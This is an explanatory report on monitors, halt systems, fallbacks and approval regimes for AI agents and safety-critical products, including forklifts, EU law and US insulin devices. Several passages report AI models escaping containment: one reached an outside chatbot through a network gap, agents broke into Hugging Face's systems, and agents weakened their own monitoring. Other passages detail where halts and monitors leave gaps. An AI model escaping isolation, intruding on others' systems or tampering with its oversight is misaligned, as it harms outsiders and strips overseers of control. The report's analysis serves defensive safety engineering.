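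Suppose the service misses the deadline for one call in 200, and a company's agents make 2,000 calls a day. If the setting is "allow", ten calls a day go ahead unchecked. These calls may well be riskier than average, because long or unusual requests probably take longest to analyse. If the setting is "block", ten tasks a day stop, some of them halfway.

A retry avoids most of this trade-off. It is safe because asking the service again changes nothing in the outside world. If delays are independent, only one call in 40,000 misses both deadlines, or one every 20 days. Retries do not help when the service is down for an hour. Microsoft also requires the service to offer a health check, but this check is part of the setup, so passing it does not replace a regular heartbeat.

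Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead. If auto mode is not available to a session, the session starts in Manual, so the agent relies on the user's approval. Fixed rules that forbid an action or require the agent to ask the user apply before the second model reviews the action, so a mistake by that model cannot override them.

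According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the user eventually receives a prompt if the second model keeps blocking the agent. Arantic, an unofficial copy of the documentation, puts the limit at three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This limit also restricts repeated proposals. A scripted run has no user to ask, and the unofficial guide claudefa.st states that the session ends when the limit is reached. Ending the session is safe only if the agent's work can be interrupted safely.

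Designers have three main choices for what an agent may do while its checker is down.

| Policy | What the agent may do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block everything | Nothing | Half-finished work, locks and open ports stay as they are |
| Allow read-only actions | Look at files, records and logs | A web request can carry private data out, and a heavy query can slow a live database |
| Continue under a short-lived permission | Specified actions until the permission expires | Nobody catches a mistake in those actions |

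When the checker is down, blocking every action is suitable for the migration that runs in batches, because stopping between batches does no harm. But it would also prevent the agent that opened a port from closing it. A permission to close the port, valid for one minute, would let that agent finish. The checker has to issue this permission before the agent opens the port, because it cannot issue anything once it is down.

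An agent's permission to act while its monitor is down should be narrow. An agent that takes two actions a second can take 120 in a minute. If one action in 10,000 is a dangerous error, allowing the agent to take any action for one minute carries about a 1.2 percent risk of such an error per outage.

Read-only access is useful when people need information to deal with the problem. Nowaczyk describes an agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles and finds that one is overheating. If a check fails, the agent takes no action, explains why and calls a person. It could instead default to monitoring the vehicle or reducing its power, which is reversible and has a fixed limit. Reducing the power seems better if the person might take an hour to respond, because an overheating battery can get worse in that time.

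### OpenAI's halt system

On 9 November 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced Control Room, which can halt any job that uses a model on its research infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identification number and sends it with each request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room instructs the engines to refuse the job's requests.

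According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of the decision. The delay comes from a cache, which lets engines treat a recent approval as a short-lived permission instead of checking every time. If a job makes 100 requests a second, a 35-second cache can replace 3,500 checks with one.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers constantly rewrite the code of individual jobs. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that the company continually searches for engines running without the check. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request, so all research jobs covered by this rule stop together. Stopping them doesn't block roads, as stopping a fleet of cars can, and a training run can usually resume from a checkpoint.

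If an agent writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, it can write 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for a script of a few hundred lines. If it takes one action a second, it can take 35 actions in that time, and 1,000 agents working on the same job can take 35,000. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, one agent can send about 4.4 gigabytes. A command that deletes a database may take less than a second.

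The halt also leaves other software running. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may continue without further model output. A script an agent has already started could therefore go on deleting files.

Containment has to limit the damage in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break out, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If the isolation holds, the 4.4 gigabytes cannot leave. Continual tests are better evidence than a single inspection because the attacking models improve along with the models being contained. Still, a failed attack shows only that those models did not find a way out in the time they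 had.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a system decides to stop the job. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. Diario TI reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should, which a faster halt would not have resolved. Someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

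OpenAI had already announced in August that it would halt a process if staff could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. With an alert after 15 minutes and a halt that took 35 seconds, that rule would have ended the run after about 46 minutes. Guidelines OpenAI published in late September recommend a system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

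For slower incidents, 35 seconds is quick enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

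An abrupt halt is also easier to accept in research than in ordinary work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's employees can give models access to Slack, code and internal infrastructure. Halting an agent there could leave work half-finished, like the half-converted price table, so those tasks need checkpoints and transactions as well as a fast stop.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

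Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance, but they usually can't do the equivalent for a software agent, because nobody has defined its recoverable set or verified a fallback controller. The agent's environment includes other companies' services and people who read its messages, and no equation predicts how those people will respond. An agent can also go from a harmless state to an irreversible one with a single command, whereas a car approaches a wall gradually. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

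The monitor also has to check the combined effect of actions. OpenAI argues that checking actions individually is not enough for models that work alone for hours or weeks. For example, 200 payments of $450 would each pass a $500 per-payment limit but total $90,000. A payment monitor can prevent this by limiting the running total, just as an insulin pump's limit has to count insulin that has not yet acted.

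In other ways, software is easier to protect than a car. An engineer can copy a database and test a command on the copy. For the systems it controls, a company can define the recoverable set as every state from which a tested procedure restores correct data in an acceptable time, and use that procedure as the fallback.

Actions that affect outsiders can stay recoverable for a while if the system holds them back. Suppose a company holds every payment before sending it, and the fallback cancels all the payments still on hold. The fallback works only if

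hold time > time to detect the error + time to decide + time to halt.

Given the times from OpenAI's September incident and its August rule, the hold would have to last more than 46 minutes. Halting instantly would shorten the hold by only 35 seconds, while detecting errors twice as fast would shorten it by seven and a half minutes.

The monitor must also keep running until the fallback has finished. AI agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the monitor's code, settings and records should be stored where the agent cannot change them. Lu and Bengio propose an additional monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports separately to a person or a control system.

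Lu and Bengio also propose that a separate model make the predictions a recoverable set requires. This model, trained to forecast consequences but not rewarded for bringing them about, would estimate the effects of each important action. Before an agent installed a software patch, for instance, the model would estimate the chance that the patch would interrupt an essential service. Other software would compare the estimate with a threshold, then allow the patch, ask a person or start a fallback. Lu and Bengio support this design with an analysis of recent incidents but do not test it, and they do not specify what the fallback would do. Nowaczyk is more specific about fallbacks, proposing reversible commands and simulations before each action, but gives a worked example rather than an experiment.

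In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a system they have tried with real users for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. A second model checks what the first proposes to say against rules for the whole conversation, and can block it, request another version or change the subject. They concede that the system gives no absolute formal guarantee, because it cannot measure the state of a conversation exactly and social norms are hard to turn into rules. A safe fallback is also easier to provide in a conversation, where a more careful reply is usually available, than after a mistaken payment.

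A company can test its own fallback by running the price migration on a copy of the database, halting it at a random moment, running the restore procedure and comparing every price with the original. If 300 such trials all succeed, the company can be 95 percent confident that the procedure fails after fewer than 1 percent of halts of that kind.

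## What it means for one approval to depend on another

A company that owns both its agent and its database can test the fallback whenever it likes, but many products depend on a unit that another company makes. Suppose one company sells a driverless forklift, and another sells a laser monitor that detects people in front of the forklift and cuts its power, which makes its spring brakes close. The forklift is safe only with the monitor fitted. The two companies update their products on different dates, and different bodies may approve them. A regulator who approves the forklift therefore has to make assumptions about a monitor that may change after the approval.

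The forklift travels at up to 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². If the monitor cuts the power within 0.2 seconds, the forklift covers up to 0.4 metres before it brakes and 1 metre in the second it takes to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 metres in those 1.2 seconds. Together they cover 3.3 metres, so a monitor with a range of 3.5 metres is just good enough.

### Four ways to approve a pair

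The regulator can handle the dependence in four ways:

1. Approve the whole assembly, meaning this forklift with this monitor, tested together.
2. Approve the forklift against stated assumptions about the monitor. The forklift's maker or buyer then has to show that the actual monitor meets them.
3. Approve each unit for use only with an approved unit of the other type, so that any approved forklift may work with any approved monitor.
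4. Approve the forklift and control the monitor through permission to operate. A warehouse may run the forklift only while it has a suitable working monitor, and an inspector can withdraw the permission.

US rules for insulin pumps and dosing software rely on approved types, while operating permissions are common for drones and driverless cars.

Approving units separately requires far fewer approvals than approving whole assemblies. Five forklift models and four monitors make 20 possible assemblies but only nine units. If each forklift's software changes monthly and each monitor changes yearly, whole-assembly approval requires 260 new approvals a year, while separate approval requires 64. But separate approval can miss problems that arise only when a particular forklift and monitor are combined. If one assembly in 50 has such a problem, independently of the others, there is a 33 percent chance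 that at least one of the 20 does.

### Approval as a contract

Approval against stated assumptions has the form of a contract. If the monitor meets the requirements in its interface specification, the forklift will satisfy its safety property, which here is that it hits nobody. The approval doesn't establish that the monitor meets those requirements. Someone still has to show that, and if the monitor does not meet them, the approval guarantees nothing.

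The forklift's accident rate also depends on the monitor. Let F be the forklift's accident rate while the monitor meets its specification, and M the rate at which the monitor breaches it. If every breach leads to an accident, the total accident rate is at most F + M. For a forklift approved at 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, with a monitor that breaches its specification once in a million hours, this bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, or 11 times the rate on the forklift's certificate.

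In a useful specification, every requirement for the monitor is one that an engineer can test on the monitor alone, such as "Cut the power within 0.2 seconds when a person comes within 3.5 metres." An engineer can't test "Catch 95 percent of the forklift's dangerous errors" this way, because Terrosi and colleagues showed that the share of errors a monitor catches can change with the controller. The specification also has to cover the dust and light the monitor must tolerate, how it identifies its version, and what each unit does when the other stops communicating. It includes requirements for the forklift too, such as staying below 2 m/s.

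Some terms concern both units. Winther and Fredriksen consider a plant whose ordinary control program also keeps it safe. Engineers want to add an AI controller, with a monitor that hands control back to the old program when necessary. They need evidence for three claims:

- The monitor detects that the plant has left its defined bounds and transfers control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old program can avoid an unsafe state from there.
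- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail.

The monitor's maker can test detection, and the old program's maker can test recovery. Neither maker can establish the last claim alone, because it depends on how somebody connects the parts.

### Approvals that assume each other

Suppose the forklift has no speed limiter, because its maker relies on the monitor to cut the power above 2 m/s. The monitor calculates speed from its laser readings, which become unreliable above 2 m/s. The two approvals are then:

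- If the monitor works, the forklift stays below 2 m/s.
- If the forklift stays below 2 m/s, the monitor works.

Now the AI accelerates to 3 m/s. The monitor's readings fail and it does not cut the power, so the forklift keeps moving. The forklift would need 5.6 metres to stop for an approaching pedestrian, but the monitor's range is 3.5 metres. Both approvals are still true as written, because each guarantee applies only under a condition that no longer holds. Together they rule out the cases where exactly one unit misbehaves, but not the case where both do.

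Circular assumptions are sometimes valid. If both units start properly, and each behaves properly in the next cycle as long as the other has done so in every cycle so far, neither can be the first to go wrong. The same kind of induction justifies the switching rule. The argument fails here because the forklift can exceed 2 m/s before the monitor has done anything wrong. It also doesn't protect against a part that breaks.

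An independently tested fallback can remove the circular dependence between the two approvals. Suppose the forklift has a small braking circuit with its own wheel sensor, which applies the brakes when the speed reaches 2 m/s or the monitor's heartbeat stops. Engineers test it with the AI and the monitor disconnected, so the result doesn't depend on either. The speed limit then holds whatever the AI or the monitor does, so the monitor's approval can rely on the limit, and the forklift's approval can rely on the monitor. If the circuit took its speed reading from the AI's computer instead, the approvals would again depend on each other.

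A regulator can look for circular dependencies by drawing an arrow from each approval to every approval it assumes. If a path of arrows leads back to its start, at least one approval on that path needs evidence that doesn't depend on the others, or the makers need an induction argument that covers them all.

### When the monitor changes or disappears

Suppose the monitor's maker issues version 2. It detects crouching people, whom version 1 often missed, but takes 0.35 seconds to cut the power instead of 0.2. The distance needed rises from 3.3 to 3.9 metres, which is beyond the monitor's range. The new monitor is better by its maker's measure, but it makes the forklift less safe for somebody walking towards it. The table compares what happens under each approval structure, and if the maker withdraws the monitor instead.

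| Approval structure | Version 2 arrives | The maker withdraws the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Whole assembly | Nobody may fit it until the regulator has approved the new assembly. Tests should reveal the longer stopping distance. | Existing forklifts can run while their monitors last. Each replacement creates a new assembly to approve. |
| Stated assumptions | The forklift's maker checks the specification and finds that version 2 is too slow. | Any monitor that meets the specification can replace it. |
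| Approved types | The regulator tests version 2 against the rules for all monitors. If it fails, nobody may use it with any forklift. | Buyers can switch to another approved monitor, if one exists. |
| Operating permission | The warehouse reports the change, and the inspector can lower the speed limit or suspend the permission. | The forklift keeps its approval but stays parked until the warehouse has a suitable monitor. |

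Whole-assembly approval handles the slower response best, but it also delays protection for crouching people. If approval instead rests on stated assumptions, the forklift's maker could adopt version 2 quickly by lowering the top speed to 1.8 m/s, which brings the distance back within 3.5 metres. This works only if the maker hears about the change, and if version 2 arrives overnight as an automatic update, nobody checks it against those assumptions.

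One protection is to put the monitor's version number in every heartbeat and have the braking circuit reject versions it doesn't recognise. An unannounced update would then stop every forklift in the warehouse at once, so the contract should also require notice of updates and a way to go back to version 1.

Approved types make it easy to replace a monitor, but every forklift has to be safe with the slowest monitor the rules allow. If the limit is 0.4 seconds, the forklift needs 4.0 metres even with a monitor that reacts in 0.2 seconds. Operating permission suits a companion unit that is partly a service, such as a remote centre, because staff shortages can lower its quality without any new version. The weakness of operating permission is that the warehouse has to report changes, though it probably understands the monitor least.

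How quickly owners must act depends on why the monitor was withdrawn. If the maker only stops selling it, owners have time to find another. If the maker recalls it because of a dangerous defect, the safety argument for every forklift fails on the same day. Replacing the monitors on 3,000 forklifts at 20 a day would take 150 working days. The forklifts can be parked safely in the meantime, but switching off an insulin pump could harm the patient. The approval for a product that cannot safely stop should therefore specify in advance what the product may do until the replacement monitor arrives.

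### How makers pass assumptions to each other

Engineers had to solve this problem long before AI, because most complex products contain parts designed by suppliers who did not know what the final product would be.

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, calls a part developed without a particular vehicle in mind a *safety element out of context*. Its developer writes down the safety requirements and conditions of use it assumes, and designs the part to satisfy them. A chip maker might assume that a separate circuit checks the chip's supply voltage. The chip is approved against these stated assumptions, and the company that puts it in a car has to confirm that each one is true of that car. If one is not, somebody has to change the car or the chip, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

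Under IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, the supplier's assumptions go into a *safety manual*. It describes what the part does, how it can fail and how often, which failures its own diagnostics detect, and how often the user has to test for the rest. These figures hold only if the user meets the manual's conditions. The same monitor that was out of action for about one danger in 230 with yearly tests would be out of action for about one in 46 if its owner tested it every five years.

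Aviation adds a test of the complete system. In modular avionics, several aircraft functions share the same computers, and each program has its own memory and time slots so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. Under the industry's guidance, DO-297, the authority can accept a computing module, then a program that runs on it, then the modules and programs together, and finally their installation in the aircraft. A supplier can reuse the evidence for an accepted module on another aircraft, but acceptance of the module alone never permits anyone to fly with it. When a module changes, engineers work out which later steps to repeat.

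Standards for AI are less mature. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies uses of AI partly by how close the AI is to a safety function. An AI controller behind a separate protection system is not part of the safety function, but it can still affect safety indirectly by making the protection system act more often. The report has another category for AI that is isolated well enough to have no such effect. A more demanding document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2025. For cars, ISO published a specification on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

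### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on existing product laws to decide how makers of lifts, toys, medical devices and other listed products prove that the AI inside them is safe. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed several of the Act's definitions and dates.

AI in a product is "high-risk" if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed laws, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product because of risks to health or safety. A product that needs outside assessment only because it might cause radio interference, for example, does not meet the second condition.

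A component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger either. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or similar functions, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A learned monitor fits the purpose-based definition easily. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists supervising another safety system and triggering a safe stop among its examples of safety functions. The primary controller is harder to classify. The draft describes AI that improves the efficiency of a household gas appliance. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if, given the appliance's design, a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

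By that reasoning, a simple gas detector that always shuts off the burner in time might take the AI out of the category. The draft gives no rule for how reliable such a safeguard must be. The detector contains no AI, so the AI Act would not cover it, and product law alone would govern the part that safety most depends on. The Commission issued the draft in May 2026, before the amended definition took effect, and such guidelines do not bind the courts.

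A buyer who sees that a high-risk monitor complies with the Act cannot conclude that anyone outside the company has examined or tested it. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are standards the EU recognises as a way to comply. Under the amended Act, the manufacturer may still assess its own product if it also follows recognised standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

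The Act comes closest to whole-assembly approval. According to the Commission's draft, assessors should evaluate a safety component as part of the product's overall safety assessment, even if its maker also sells it separately. A learned door monitor that ten lift makers buy would therefore be part of ten assessments, though its supplier could presumably reuse much of the evidence.

### Fail-safe plans, suppliers and dates

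The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with other systems. Makers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fail-safe plan is therefore one option, not a requirement. The article doesn't define a safe state or set a time for reaching one, so a lift maker has to take both from the law and standards for lifts.

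The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply, and the 2026 amendments allow fines for breaches. Components that a third party makes publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A lift maker that builds its monitor from free software may therefore find that nobody is obliged to explain how that software fails. Even where an agreement is compulsory, the Act does not require it to cover notice of version 2 or a minimum supply period, so the lift maker should negotiate both.

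A company that turns ordinary AI into a high-risk system becomes responsible for it under the Act. For example, a lift maker might adapt software that counts shoppers to detect people in a lift doorway. The original developer then has to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the lift maker access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its software into a high-risk system. A developer can avoid this duty with one sentence in its documentation, so a lift maker should check for that sentence before starting.

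These requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed separately, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

Products already on sale don't have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. For example, if a lift maker sells its first lift with a learned door monitor in June 2028, it can keep selling the same model after August without meeting them. If it makes a significant change to the monitor's design in September, it has to meet them all. The rule protects existing products from sudden withdrawal, but it also gives the maker a reason to postpone a redesign, even if it would be safer.

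### Machinery and self-evolving monitors

Forklifts now follow a different route because the 2026 amendments removed machinery from the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Caroli (2026) reported in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament had wanted to go further and exempt every regulated product sector, arguing that a second layer of oversight would duplicate work and raise costs.

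Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves AI in machinery without equivalent duties for two years. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker and does not brake, leaving no record of why. The objection about timing is weaker than it looks, because the AI Act's requirements for other products also do not start until August 2028. The greater danger is that the Commission's rules for machinery will be late or weaker.

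The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, already has some rules for what it calls "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. Safety components with such behaviour always need an outside assessment, even if the maker follows every harmonised standard. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The maker must also enable safety-related decisions to be recorded and the data to be kept for a year, which partly addresses the complaint about missing records. These rules do not replace the AI Act's requirements on training data and quality management.

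The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly fits a monitor that keeps learning in the warehouse, but it is less clear whether it fits a network that the maker trained once and then froze. Whether an outside body has to examine the monitor could depend on the answer.

The Machinery Regulation allows more modular approval of learned safety systems than the Commission's draft allows for AI under other product laws. If a forklift maker builds its own self-evolving monitor into the machine, the compulsory outside assessment covers only the monitor. If it buys a monitor that another company has already put on the market as a safety component, the supplier is responsible for that component's assessment. The forklift maker remains responsible for the safety of the complete machine, including whether the monitor reacts quickly enough for it.

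The regulation also requires one form of dependence. If an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisory function, which lets a person follow it remotely and stop it, the machine must be unable to operate while that function is inactive. In effect, it must fail closed. That is reasonable for a forklift on a level floor, but a machine on a slope or carrying a raised load needs a safe way to stop first.

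### Approving the whole or the parts

One reason to approve the whole assembly is that accidents often come from how parts interact. The National Academies note that a safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of every aspect of the system. For example, testing the Airbus A340's fuel-level monitor alone would not have revealed that the warning computer would ignore its alarm. When two regulators each examine one unit, it may be nobody's job to look for such faults.

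The case for modular approval is strongest where a protection system is already independent of the controller, as in many nuclear plants. Winther and Fredriksen describe how engineers could add AI to such a plant. In every control cycle, a monitor selects either the AI or the old control program to run the plant. The protection system is unchanged, so the only addition the safety argument needs is evidence that the AI and its monitor cannot interfere with it. The monitor is there to prevent needless shutdowns. The AI could even keep learning in operation, which would be almost impossible if every change required the plant to be approved again. The argument assumes that the protection system can cope if the AI makes it act more often.

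Slow approval can also lead to deaths. Suppose a software flaw causes one accident per 100,000 hours of operation, and 1,000 forklifts each run for 2,000 hours while the regulator examines the repaired version. The flaw causes 20 accidents in that time. A regulator who wants to approve every assembly therefore needs a faster procedure for urgent repairs, or the power to restrict the forklifts until the repaired version is approved.

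The stepwise method from aviation is probably the best compromise for the forklift. The regulator approves the braking circuit and the monitor separately, each on its own evidence, then requires a short test of each pair that covers stopping distance, lost heartbeats and shared parts. If each test takes a day, the 20 pairs take 20 days, and a new monitor adds five days. The method works here because an engineer can check the monitor's specification without the AI. For a learned pedestrian detector whose coverage depends on which AI is driving, a day of tests would establish very little, so the regulator should approve the detector and the AI together.

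## Insulin pumps, glucose sensors and dosing software in United States regulation

In medicine, approval by type has been tried longest in American diabetes care, where three different companies may make the glucose sensor, the dosing software and the insulin pump of one automated system.

### From one fixed system to three device types

Until 2019, according to the FDA's announcement of the first interoperable pump, the agency either cleared a pump as a stand-alone device or approved it as part of a single, predefined system. Predefined systems belonged to class III, the highest-risk class, so a company that wanted to offer a different sensor generally had to apply for approval of the system again.

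The FDA replaced this with three device types in class II, the middle risk class. Each type has its own "special controls", requirements that every device of that type must meet. The maker of a later device can use the 510(k) procedure, which requires showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA "clears" such a device instead of approving it.

| Device type | Rule | Job | First device |
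|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated continuous glucose monitor | 21 CFR 862.1355 | Measures glucose and sends the readings to other devices | Dexcom G6, March 2018 |
| Alternate controller enabled pump | 21 CFR 880.5730 | Delivers insulin and accepts commands from outside software | Tandem t:slim X2, February 2019 |
| Interoperable automated glycemic controller | 21 CFR 862.1356 | Calculates doses and commands the pump | Tandem Control-IQ, December 2019 |

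The pump type therefore existed for ten months before any controller of the matching type. Muoio reported that the FDA based its Control-IQ decision on a randomised trial of 168 patients.

### How alike two approved units are

The sensor rule sets accuracy requirements that an engineer can check on the sensor alone. For readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the maker must show with 95 percent confidence that more than 70 percent are within 15 percent of the true value, and more than 99 percent within 40 percent. A sensor that reports every five minutes sends 288 readings a day, so one that barely passed could send nearly three a day that are wrong by more than 40 percent, and the controller has to handle them.

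The pump rule sets no such figures. Makers choose their own accuracy specifications, test against them and publish the results, which differ a good deal. The table compares two pumps of the same legal type, using the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for a pump from DEKA Research and Development and its decision summary for Tandem's Mobi.

| | DEKA pump | Tandem Mobi |
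|---|---|---|
| Doses of 0.05 units delivered to within 5 percent | 35% | 62% |
| Highest continuous rate | 30 units an hour | 15 units an hour |
| Typical time to detect a blockage at 0.1 units an hour | 1 hour 55 minutes | 17 hours 11 minutes |
| Longest time to detect it | 3 hours 9 minutes | 36 hours |

At that rate, a patient could miss 3.6 units of insulin before the Mobi raised an alarm, and about 0.3 units with the DEKA pump. Few patients stay at such a low rate for long, and both pumps detect blockages much sooner at higher rates. But a controller that assumes the pump will report any blockage within four hours would be safe with the DEKA pump and unsafe with the Mobi. Two pumps of this type are not necessarily interchangeable, so the controller's maker has to add its own requirements.

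### What the controller's maker has to show

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the conditions for the controller. The controller may take readings only from a cleared integrated glucose sensor and may command only a cleared pump that accepts outside commands. The FDA can allow a different sensor or pump if it decides that the device is designed well enough for the controller to meet the remaining conditions.

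The maker of the dosing software must specify the performance it requires of connected devices, such as the sensor's accuracy, and explain how it will ensure that they meet those requirements. It must do the same for the device that runs the software, which may be the patient's own phone. The interface specification must provide for secure pairing, reliable transmission and the sharing of information such as the pump's battery level and the sensor's remaining life. It must also ensure that the controller remains safe when it receives data outside the expected range.

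The controller's maker, like the pump's maker, must show that therapy stays safe when the link between the two devices is lost. The controller maker's tests must cover events, such as a blocked tube, that the pump cannot report until the link is back.

Like the pump, the controller must keep a record of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. If a patient's glucose falls dangerously overnight, investigators can use this record to decide which device to examine first. They should start with the pump if it delivered 3 units when the controller ordered 1, and with the sensor if the pump delivered the 1 unit ordered but the sensor had reported 190 mg/dL when the true value was 110. Because three companies may be involved and each may suspect the other two, the controller's maker must also plan with the makers of connected devices how to divide responsibility for handling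 complaints, investigating problems and reporting harm.

Finally, the label must name the compatible devices and the configurations in which patients may use them. A patient can't assume that any cleared sensor will work with any cleared controller.

These conditions mostly don't specify how well a device must perform. Apart from the limits on sensors and pumps, most require something "appropriate, as determined by FDA". This gives the agency room to judge unfamiliar designs, but a manufacturer cannot tell from the rule alone how long an outage its controller must tolerate.

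### What happens when readings stop

Cleared controllers handle missing readings differently. SmartAdjust, the controller in Insulet's Omnipod 5 system, recalculates the dose every five minutes. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it enters a limited mode in which the patient receives no more than the preprogrammed rate, according to the FDA's decision summary. Automatic dosing resumes when a valid reading arrives, and the patient doesn't need to reset anything. The iLet controller, which the FDA cleared in May 2023 (FDA, 2023), can instead continue dosing for a limited time using finger-stick readings that the patient enters by hand.

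Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose technology is closer to a pure monitor. The patient runs the pump manually, and the software suspends insulin when glucose is low or likely to become low within 30 minutes. A suspension lasts from 30 minutes to two hours, unless the patient ends it. The two-hour maximum limits the harm if the sensor is wrong. For the patient in the earlier example, whose glucose rises by 40 mg/dL an hour without insulin, a needless two-hour suspension would raise glucose by 80 mg/dL.

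A clinical study gives a rough idea of this monitor's coverage. Researchers tried to lower the glucose of 71 people and succeeded in 69. Of those 69, 42 (61 percent) avoided a hypoglycaemic event, according to the company's summary in the clearance from the FDA (2025). The study had no comparison group, so some of the 42 might have avoided one without the monitor.

Many makers avoid one of the links by putting the controller inside the pump. SmartAdjust, Medtronic's SmartGuard and Control-IQ all work this way, though each has a separate clearance from its pump. When DEKA did the same, the FDA noted in its decision summary that no additional secure connection was needed. This design still needs a wireless link to the sensor, and a failure of the pump's computer or battery stops both the controller and the fallback rate.

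### Adding a sensor or a pump

A maker that wants its controller to work with a new sensor or pump goes through roughly these steps:

1. The two companies exchange interface specifications and agree who will investigate faults.
2. The controller's maker tests the new device against its own requirements, including lost links, implausible data and event records.
3. If the new device could change the doses patients receive, the maker supports it with a simulation or a clinical study.
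4. The maker checks whether the change fits a plan that the FDA has already reviewed. If it does not and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker submits a new 510(k) application.
5. The maker updates the software so that it accepts the device, and adds the device to the label.

The plan in step 4 is usually a *predetermined change control plan*. It describes future changes, the tests each must pass and the likely effect on safety. Once the FDA has cleared the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

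The first clearance takes a lot of work, but later ones may need much less, as SmartGuard illustrates. For the August 2025 clearance, Medtronic ran a study at 25 American sites in which 212 people completed treatment with one of its own sensors, the Simplera Sync. To support the use of a second sensor, the Guardian 4, it simulated 88 days of treatment in virtual patients. The clearance lists Medtronic's own sensors separately from integrated sensors, so it apparently relies on the exception for alternative devices.

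A simulation costs far less than a second trial and is probably a sensible substitute when the two sensors are similar. Its weakness is that the simulated sensor fails only in the ways the simulation's designers thought of.

In January 2026 the FDA extended SmartGuard's use to adults with type 2 diabetes through a separate application, according to its decision summary. Another clearance followed on 3 February. It took 71 days, used no new clinical evidence and included a change plan for connecting further devices, according to a copy of the FDA document published by Innolitics, a consultancy. The newest SmartGuard clearance (FDA, 2026) came on 9 July, 28 days after the application arrived, and also included a change plan.

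A change to the dosing itself can take longer. Insulet applied in June 2025 to add a lower glucose target of 100 mg/dL to the Omnipod 5, and the FDA cleared the change 176 days later. The main clinical evidence, according to the copy of the clearance at Innolitics, was a comparison of simulated results at the new target with real patients' results at 110 mg/dL.

### Tidepool Loop, a controller without a pump

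In principle, these rules let a company get a controller cleared before finding a pump for it to control. Tidepool, a Californian non-profit, tested this with an iPhone app based on Loop, software that people with diabetes had written for themselves.

The FDA cleared the Tidepool Loop app on 23 January 2023, 767 days after Tidepool applied. The clearance covered use with pumps that met prespecified criteria. In the clearance letter, reproduced by Innolitics, the FDA said it had reviewed Tidepool's procedure for connecting and validating new devices. Tidepool could add a pump without a new application if it followed that procedure.

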